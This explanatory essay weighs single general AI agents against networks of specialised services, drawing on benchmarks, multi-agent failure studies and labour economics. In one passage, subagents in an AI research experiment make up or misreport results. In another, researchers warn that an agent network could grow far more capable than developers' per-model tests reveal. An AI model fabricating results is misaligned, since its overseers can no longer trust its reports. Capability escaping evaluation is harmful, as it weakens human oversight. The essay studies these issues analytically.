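An agent that sometimes achieves very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next moment doesn't need one. It can pick the switch most likely to light the lamp without knowing how likely that is. Agents also don't need to know much about rare events, because a small absolute error in a rare event's estimated probability can be many times the probability itself.

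The competence assumption is demanding because it covers every goal up to the given length. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet it, in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

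The proof treats an agent as anything that turns a goal and a history of events into an action, whatever is inside it. It therefore doesn't show that a wide range of goals requires one integrated system. A group of specialists with a dispatcher counts as one agent if their joint behaviour is good enough. The group as a whole must then contain an accurate model, but no single member has to. One service could model the kitchen and another the garden, though something would still have to compare the chances of success in each when a goal involved both. The proof also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in such a model. It leaves open whether the agent uses a model to plan.

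The theorem is less relevant to open-ended tasks than it first appears, because it covers only goals with an exact test of success. "Find the most promising cause of ulcers to investigate" has no such test. The theorem is about breadth, and Richens and colleagues conclude from it that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in. Where learning that model is infeasible, nobody can guarantee that the agent will succeed at long tasks. A specialist only needs a model of its own part of the world.

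### Covering the space of tasks with tiles

Drexler describes how a collection of services could handle requests that nobody anticipated. He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space like a tile, and broader services cover larger regions. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can yet do. If software represents both requests and services as vectors (lists of numbers), it can find the right service for a request by looking for the service vector nearest to the request's. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 nearby vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds.

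Suppose the owner of a vineyard wants a device that listens for a newly arrived insect pest and warns her when it hears one. No such service exists. In an invented version with only three numbers per vector, standing for sound, pictures and insects, her request would go through these steps:

1. The system represents the request as (1, 0, 1), because it involves sound and insects but no pictures.
2. It compares the request with the available services. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for a perfect match. A birdsong identifier at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.71, and a service that recognises insects in photographs, at (0, 1, 1), scores 0.5.
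3. If the system requires at least 0.9, neither service is close enough, so it treats the request as a gap.
4. It passes the request to a service that builds services. This one takes the birdsong identifier, the nearest match, and trains it further on recordings of insects. The first user has to wait, and someone has to supply the recordings and computing power.
5. If that fails, perhaps because too few recordings exist, the request goes to a broader and more expensive research service. It looks for a different network design, training method or source of data.
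6. The finished detector gets a vector of its own, so the next vineyard owner's request finds it immediately.

Drexler considers an arrangement like this to be general intelligence. In slides for a workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI". He therefore agrees that handling unlisted requests takes a general system, but denies that the system has to be a single agent.

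### Does the part that recognises a gap have to be general?

The request for an insect detector was easy to match to a service because the owner had already decided what she needed. If she asks instead why her harvest is shrinking, services for soil, weather, pests and accounting are all somewhat close matches, and her question doesn't determine which to use. Drexler lists interpreting requests and asking for clarification among the services the system would need, but a service that can interpret any request must have some knowledge of nearly every subject.

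A dispatcher isn't necessarily a general system. As Drexler points out about translation, a narrow task can need broad knowledge of the world. A dispatcher receives a request and returns the name of a service, a follow-up question or "none". It is specialised by the definition based on what users can ask for, although its training has to be as broad as the requests it receives. The obvious way to build one today is to start from a general language model, an approach Drexler did not foresee in 2019.

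The dispatcher can also miss a gap, which is a more serious problem. With a lower threshold in step 3, it would have accepted the birdsong identifier, which might then have misidentified every insect as a warbler. Two tasks can have similar descriptions even though a service that is good at one is useless for the other. Drexler suggests adjusting the vectors until distance predicts how well a service will perform. This requires records of how services performed on similar tasks, and the more unusual a task is, the fewer such records exist.

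Filling the gap can be harder still. Adapting a network to new recordings is fairly routine, but some gaps need a new idea. Drexler expected fundamental innovations, and the choice of what an automated search should cover, to depend on human insight for some time. If they still depend on it, his services can cover only the tasks that people already know how to approach. Two tests from 2026 show how much AI systems can do without that help.

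### Sixty-eight open problems

An unsolved problem in mathematics is partly open-ended, because nobody can list the steps to a solution, but a computer can check one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, chose the 68 he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open. A solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it.

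The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with one attempt per problem and a limit of \$300 and 72 hours. They could run algebra software, hand parts of a job to subagents (further copies of a model) and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

The low scores don't show that these problems are too hard for AI. A model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known results missing from Lean's library. A larger budget might also help. AI had already solved some important Erdős problems. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its system had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI reports Bloom's estimate that AI had solved three to five problems of this standard before the test. But companies rarely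 disclose their failed attempts or costs, so only a test with fixed problems and a fixed budget gives a success rate.

The result is some evidence against the idea that breadth is enough for open-ended work, but it isn't evidence for specialised systems, because none was tested. The nearest comparison Adamczewski and Bloom describe is a system built to search for formal proofs, which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine, or slightly under 3%. The two percentages are not comparable, because that set included variants and parts of problems and had not been selected for difficulty.

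### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested tasks whose answers no computer can check. They found two research groups that had each submitted a paper, not yet public, to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each group gave an AI agent the central question of its paper without hinting at promising approaches. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

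The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose program called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, \$3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

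The agent did worst at deciding what to do next. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, when the first method it tried gave some positive results. On the other question, it ran small tests of six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, although it had more than four days left. It spent less than half of the \$3,000 on either question.

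A separate AI reviewer read the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never started again with a new design. In Drexler's terms, one component recognised the gap and another failed to fill it. But both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have approved a good one.

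Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, and saw most of the same failures. Three runs on two questions are very little evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

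The same kind of general system can be very good at tasks with a clear measure of success even if it is poor at tasks without one. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. In their own earlier test, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app.

This suggests that agents can already do much of the work in step 4 of Drexler's proposal, which involves adapting an existing design. The research service in step 5 looks much less ready when a request needs a new idea. The result also adds little to the case for general systems, because the agent failed despite its broad knowledge. The agent could also divide its work among subagents. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in which a subagent made up or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five. Dividing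 the work helped with checking, but both papers still suffered from poor choices that the main agent made at the start.

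## How well do coordinated specialists work in practice?

In principle, many specialists could provide a general service if something split each job among them and combined the results. Whether this works depends on how much information gets lost between specialists and how many errors get past the checks.

### One report, four agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe how a group of AI agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools, could write a financial report on a company:

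1. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits the job into finding sources, extracting figures, analysing them and writing.
2. It assigns the search to agent B, which finds market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, takes figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, receives the figures and the news and calculates trends.
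5. Agent A merges the results into a summary.

The example has no separate checking step, so any checking would fall to A at the end.

Suppose a footnote in the filings explains that most of this year's profit came from selling a building. C was asked for net income, so it passes on the number without the footnote. D calculates that profit has doubled, and A writes that the business is growing fast. Every agent has done its part correctly, but the report is wrong. A can't easily notice, because it never saw the footnote. A single agent that had read the filing might also have overlooked the footnote, but it would have had it available while writing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe this as a general disadvantage of teams, which have to compress what they know into messages, whereas a single agent keeps its whole history in one stream.

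Real systems also lose information in cruder ways. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case, a system called AgentVerse running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, 53% of its failures were formatting errors that left it with no final answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another of its cases, agents criticised one another's answers until the correct minority view disappeared. Such failures are hard to spot because, as *MAESTRO* (2026) reports, faulty runs often finish without an error message.

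### Ten steps at 95%

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches any, the probability that the whole job succeeds is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

Suppose a checker examines every step, catches a share $c$ of the errors and has each step where it catches an error repeated once. A step then succeeds with probability $0.95+0.05\times c\times 0.95$.

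| Share of errors caught | One step succeeds | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

The timing of the check also matters. If the checker looks only at the finished job, catches 80% of the failures and has the entire job repeated once, the success rate is 79%, compared with 89% when it examines every step. Checking only at the end also adds about 3.2 extra steps per job on average, compared with 0.4.

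These figures assume that a repeated step is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. That is optimistic if the step failed because the instructions were misleading or the model lacks some knowledge, since the same model may repeat its mistake. If only half of the repeats succeed, catching 80% of the errors raises the success rate to 74%. The risk of repeated mistakes is a good reason to use different models in one system, because a second model may not make the same ones.

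A single agent also has to get all ten steps right, so the calculation doesn't count against teams in particular. But a team also has to pass the work along. Nine handovers that each succeed 99% of the time would reduce the chance of success from 60% to 55%. To do better than a single agent, a team has to gain more from checking, working in parallel or its members' skills than it loses in handovers.

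### Classifying the failures

Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues studied failures in existing systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Human experts first examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the dataset later grew to 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems, and that a language model labelled them.

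The failures fall into three groups. Some come from the design of the system, for example when an agent ignores its assigned role. Others occur when agents misunderstand each other or work towards conflicting objectives. The rest are failures to check the result properly. Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but neither was enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that more capable models won't be enough either, because even an organisation of very able people can fail if it is badly structured.

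The "specialists" in such systems are often one general model with different instructions. ChatDev, one of the seven, has a language model play a chief executive, a programmer and a tester. The study is therefore evidence about organising agents, not about whether narrow models do their own parts better. Separately trained specialists would still need to hand work to one another, and that might even be harder for them, since a narrow model may not understand a message from outside its field.

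### When does a team beat one agent?

Comparisons between teams and single agents are often unfair, because the team gets more computation. Kim and colleagues gave both the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and structure. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned work and checked the results, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct discussion among the agents.

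| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions divide naturally, since one agent can read the news while another reads filings and a third looks at the company's operations. The centralised team reached a success rate of 63.1% on them. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the result of the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already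 see it, before a third did the only necessary work. Total computation was fixed, so this left less for the task itself.

Checking did help agents avoid leaving out something they needed. The share of such errors was 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. But centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and their overall success rate was no better, at 46.3% against 46.6%. Independent teams, which had no checking, succeeded only 37.0% of the time.

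Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. If so, teams will become less useful as models improve. But the exact figure is doubtful. Debating teams did better than the single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45%, and the statistical term behind the threshold isn't significant in the paper's strictest test. The samples for the software and command-line tasks were also small, with 20 tasks for each combination.

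Other comparisons with equal budgets are less favourable to teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents did as well or better in all three model families, except when something impaired their use of the text provided. *PACE* (2026) reviews further experiments of this kind. In one, which covered 23 models, debate often did no better than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

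The agents in the main experiments were copies of one general model with different roles, so the financial result supports dividing the work but is not evidence for building separate specialists. Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on web research, but these combined general models of different strengths rather than experts in different subjects. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while debating mixed teams scored 2 points higher.

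### A small model in charge of larger ones

*ToolOrchestra* is a better test because its parts are different models. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to direct tools and other models, most of them larger than itself. It could use web search, a program that runs code, models specialised in mathematics or coding, and general models such as GPT-5. It takes up to 50 turns, and in each one it reasons about the task, calls a tool or model, and reads the reply.

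The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. A run earned a reward only if it solved the task, and the reward was higher if the run was cheap, fast and consistent with the user's tool preferences. They varied the available tools and their prices between training examples so that the orchestrator couldn't rely on one fixed set.

The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), FRAMES (factual questions) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require calling software functions). The costs are averages over the first two.

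| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 directing tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Untrained 8B model directing them | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Trained 8B orchestrator | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 performed worse when it had access to other models, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The untrained small model instead relied heavily on GPT-5. Delegation therefore seems to be a separate skill, which a strong general model may lack without specific training.

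The trained orchestrator's cost saving is more impressive than its gain in accuracy. It cost less than a third as much as GPT-5 with basic tools, but scored only two or three points higher. OpenAI reports a τ²-Bench score of 84.2 for GPT-5, which would put it ahead of the orchestrator, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that score.

The system also depended on a general model, calling GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench. When the researchers replaced the models with ones the orchestrator had not seen in training, and left out GPT-5, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0. That was still the best result of any orchestrator they tried with those models. The experiment is good evidence for combining different models under a trained orchestrator, but not for doing without a general model.

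### A market for narrow roles

An orchestrator needs information about what every part of the system can do. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the orchestrator with a market. Each agent has a condition for when it should act, a fixed bid and some wealth. At every step, control goes to the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions are met. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it and collects any reward from the task.

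Suppose a search agent bids 2, a calculating agent bids 3 and an answering agent bids 4, and they act in that order. A correct answer earns 10. The search agent pays 2 and receives 3 from the calculating agent, for a profit of 1. The calculating agent pays 3 and receives 4, also for a profit of 1. The answering agent pays 4 and receives 10, for a profit of 6, but if the answer is wrong it loses 4. An agent can therefore profit without producing an answer, as long as it leaves the job in a state where another agent will pay to continue.

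Every agent pays rent between tasks, and the system removes those that run out of money. It also creates variants of rich ones by rewriting their instructions. Each new agent bids slightly more than its current rivals, so it gets at least one chance to act.

In financial research, the market of narrow agents, each limited to one tool, reached 60.0% after training on 30 tasks, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with access to every tool to the market. It briefly multiplied into several variants but soon fell back to a single copy, while the groups specialising in company filings and web search grew to roughly five to eight agents each. The researchers say this happened because the narrow agents developed precise instructions for one job, while the generalist's instructions became long and vague.

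Every agent in a given market ran on the same general language model, whose parameters never changed. Only the prompts differed, so the result concerns the effect of instructions rather than of different machines. It suggests that a general model may work better with a narrow brief, at least on tasks that divide well.

The market's averages are also weaker than the headline figures. On a set of mathematics problems, it averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent. The paper reports an improvement from 15.9% to 57.0%, but 57.0% was the market's best run. In financial research, the market averaged 52.5%, still above the single agent's 45.0%.

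One of the other tests did include a specialised program, DOSA, designed to plan calculations on a chip so that they use little energy and time. DOSA scored 80.2 (lower is better), the market scored 39.3, and a single general agent running on the same model as the market scored 43.1. Most of the improvement over DOSA therefore came without any division of labour.

### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the number of agents. It sends the model its input, stores the history and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

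With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other, and the better run cost about \$17,000 instead of \$26,000. With reasoning set to "none", the gap was larger, at 35.2% against 96.7%.

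OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra comparison itself.

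Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

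The result is relevant to teams of specialists, although none took part in this test. With the standard harness, the model starts each move afresh from its earlier notes, as if taking over from someone else. Astra's notes were unusually precise, but it still did much worse than when it kept its earlier reasoning. Separate specialists usually exchange only messages like these notes, so they may lose much of what a single system would keep.

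Astra also showed that a general model can make its own specialised tools. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for route-finding, combat and predicting the patrols.

### General intelligence as a network

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI". Such a network would work much like Drexler's collection of services. The researchers raise the possibility because developers mostly test models one at a time and might not notice if a network of them became far more capable than any member.

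Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour networks of specialised agents, because businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough for the job. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, then let agents find and use each other's skills. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. The network might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the people did only narrow tasks and the agents set the objectives.

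As evidence, they would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information.

The main criterion needs a fair comparison. In the financial report example, no single agent can do the job, but only because each lacks some of the tools. One general agent with the search, the document reader and the code may manage alone, as single agents did on about a third of Kim and colleagues' financial tasks. A convincing test would give the network's strongest member the same tools and computing budget as the whole network, and would also replace each specialist with a copy of that member. If the network did just as well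 with the copies, its ability would come from the general model and the way the work was organised, not from the specialists.

None of the experiments above meets this standard. ToolOrchestra comes closest, but its margin over GPT-5 was small, and GPT-5 was part of the system. The proposal also becomes less likely to come true as single models improve. Tomašev and colleagues based it partly on how uneven the models of 2025 were, since they reasoned expertly about some problems and made embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. If one model fills most of those gaps, a network might still provide general intelligence more cheaply, but it would no longer be the first to provide it.

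## Do specialised tools extend human capability more than a general system would?

The comparisons so far were mostly of machines' own results. We can also judge a machine by how much more people can do with it. By that measure, a machine that does only one thing might still be better to build.

The argument for specialised tools makes three points. A tool adds most where people are weak, so a machine that can compare a protein with millions of others adds more than one that writes the letters people already write. A tool with only one job also leaves people to choose the goals, since a protein predictor can't decide which disease deserves attention. Finally, people can check the tool because somebody has stated what it is for. Economists have mainly discussed the first point, and computer-security researchers the third.

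### Complements and substitutes

A machine complements workers if it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them if it takes their place. A bulldozer complements its driver, who can earn far more than someone with a shovel. Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI research has favoured machines that substitute for workers, because many researchers since Turing's imitation game have aimed to build a machine that does what people do.

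He worries about power as well as wages. Most useful knowledge used to be in people's heads, where nobody else could own it, so employers needed those people. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it and copy it. People whose work no longer adds value might still receive a share of the wealth, but they would be in the trap his title refers to, dependent on whoever controls the machines and with no way to insist on a share.

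Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less value than people expect. Suppose Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did every job of his time, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and cheap pottery, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60% of American workers work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

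In 2023 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson similarly called for "machine usefulness" in place of machine intelligence. In *Reframing AI* (2023), an article for the Institute for the Future of Work, Acemoglu gives the example of the calculator, which isn't intelligent but saves time and lets people attempt harder problems. He contrasts it with "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. He argues that firms adopt such automation anyway, partly because Britain and the United States tax labour four or five times as heavily as spending on software and equipment.

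These arguments favour machines that complement people, but specialised machines sometimes replace them. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title, and the people who held it lost their work to machines that could only calculate. The economist James Bessen examined about 270 occupations from the 1950 American census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator, whose replacement was a highly specialised machine. Brynjolfsson himself objects to machines that copy people, not to broad ones, and he grants that narrow technologies fail on unexpected problems.

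*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through each repair, until robots can do the manual work. The other takes a trained technician's photographs, data and notes, asks further questions, recommends tests and completes the paperwork. Both tools are specialised for aircraft maintenance, but only the second extends the technician's expertise, while the first makes it unnecessary.

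One argument that AI can complement workers favours general systems over specialised ones. Older software followed fixed rules, so it suited routine tasks and was little help with tasks that needed judgement. A model that learns from examples can handle unstructured information and improvise, though it makes mistakes. These matter less when the model advises a worker, who can reject bad advice, than when it replaces the worker and has to be almost flawless. This argument will weaken if models become reliable enough to work alone.

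It is also hard to predict which kind of tool a product will be. Acemoglu and colleagues think the only technology that is unambiguously good for workers is the kind that creates new tasks for people. They are more doubtful about tools that let less expert people do expert work, since these can lower the pay of existing experts. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, replies that education does the same, and few people would call it bad for workers. He also points out that an AI teaching aid, one of Acemoglu and colleagues' favourable examples, might simply allow more people to teach.

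### When the machine is better at everything

Even if a machine does every task better than a person, it can still gain from the person's help. David Ricardo explained this principle, called comparative advantage, in 1817 using the example of English cloth and Portuguese wine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use it to argue that specialisation benefits companies and software as well as people.

Suppose a firm needs interviews and written reports, and these are the most that a person and a general machine can produce in an hour:

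| | Interviews | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 |
| Machine | 6 | 12 |

An interview takes the machine as long as two reports, but takes the person only as long as half a report. If the firm needs three interviews an hour, the machine alone can do them in 30 minutes and write six reports in the rest of the hour. If the person does two of the interviews, the machine needs only ten minutes for the third and can write ten reports. The person's help adds four reports to the total, although he could have written only one in the time his two interviews took.

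The principle doesn't guarantee a good wage. The person takes an hour to do what the machine does in 20 minutes, so a firm that can rent as many machine hours as it likes will pay him at most a third of the machine's hourly rent. His wage can't exceed \$10 an hour if the rent is \$30, and that limit drops to \$1 if the rent falls to \$3. He can still do useful work, but the wage may be too low to live on.

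Now suppose the machine is specialised and can only write reports. No machine can replace the interviewer, so the rent no longer limits his wage. If each job takes one interview and one report, he used to need 90 minutes per job and now needs 30. Three times as many jobs would keep all the interviewers busy, but if customers want no more than before, two-thirds of the working hours disappear. Brynjolfsson gives jet engines as an example of demand growing enough. They let each pilot carry passengers much further, and people wanted so many more flights that the number of pilots rose.

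This gives some support to the claim about specialised tools, because the worker's bargaining power comes from what the machine can't do. But that protection lasts only until someone builds an interviewing machine. A complete set of specialised services, like the one Drexler proposes, could replace workers as thoroughly as one general system.

Automating a whole job is harder than automating one task. Brynjolfsson notes that a radiologist has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018 he and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. General models have since extended the range of tasks that machines can do, so that result is mostly of historical interest.

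A firm can also use a general system to complement its workers, by giving it the reports and leaving the interviews to people. Whether it does so depends on prices, taxes and the workers' power to object. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a warning. Economists had recommended it on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but many of the losers received too little, even though the total gains were real.

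### How researchers use AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best-known example of a specialised tool that helps experts. Many biologists determine a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of it. The detector records the brightness of the scattered rays but not their phase (how the waves line up), which is also needed to calculate the shape. A good first guess at the shape can supply the missing phases. Researchers used to base this guess on a similar protein whose shape was already known. When no such protein exists, they can now often use an AlphaFold prediction instead.

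Predictions also help with structures too large for one method. In 2022 Martin Beck and colleagues combined AlphaFold's predictions with electron microscopy to model the scaffold of the human nuclear pore, a huge assembly of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. They fitted the detailed structures AlphaFold predicted into the overall shape they saw with the microscope.

These researchers could check AlphaFold's predictions, because the program estimates its confidence in each part of a structure and experiments can test the result. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data and found that even some made with very high confidence were wrong in places. They recommended treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind, an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that AlphaFold users submitted over 40%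 more new experimental structures. If that is right, the tool has increased laboratory work instead of replacing it, though productive laboratories may also be quicker to adopt new tools.

AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can strongly complement human work, but not that specialisation is the reason, because no general system at the time predicted protein structures well enough for researchers to compare the two.

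### More papers, fewer topics

A much larger study suggests that the benefit to individual scientists may come with a drawback for science as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural-science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

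Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Teams that used AI were also smaller, with an average of 1.99 junior members instead of 2.89, which might mean that the tools replaced some of the work juniors did.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing papers as vectors, with similar subjects close together, and calculating how widely batches of papers spread. AI papers spread 4.63% less than other papers, apparently because researchers use AI most where data are plentiful. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many researchers work on the same popular problems without much contact.

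The abstract describes the result as science studying fewer topics, which is a broader claim than the measurement supports. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, but fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so science as a whole may have covered as wide a range as before. Hao and colleagues also concede that they can't fully establish cause and effect, although scientists who used AI still had higher output than those with similar early careers who didn't.

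Most of the evidence is about specialised tools. The common methods included convolutional networks and support vector machines, which sort data into classes. Scientists usually train such models for one analysis. The study by Hao and colleagues therefore suggests that a narrow tool can greatly help its user while drawing researchers towards questions that already have large datasets. A general model might reduce this problem, since it needs less new data for each question, or it might lead everyone to the same ideas. The study's results for the years since 2023 are only preliminary, but they look similar to the earlier ones.

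*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, but results vary widely with how the AI is used. Research that adapted AI to the field's own problems did particularly well on citations and on one of the two measures of novelty. How scientists use a tool may matter as much as how general it is.

### More code than software

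Programming allows a closer comparison, because developers moved from a narrow tool to broader ones within a few years. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first tool, autocomplete, only suggests the next piece of code. Agents that edit code alongside the developer came later, followed by agents that can work on a task unsupervised. The researchers matched each new user of these tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had them.

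| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | About 1,630% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 36% | 180% |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 10% | 30% |

Developers who adopted all the tools also worked on 50% more projects. Most of the extra code therefore never became a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release.

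They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. A simplified version of their model shows how much this limits the gain. If code $X$ and human effort $H$ have equal weight, output is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

When code $X$ and human effort $H$ both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code from there while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both would double output.

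Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

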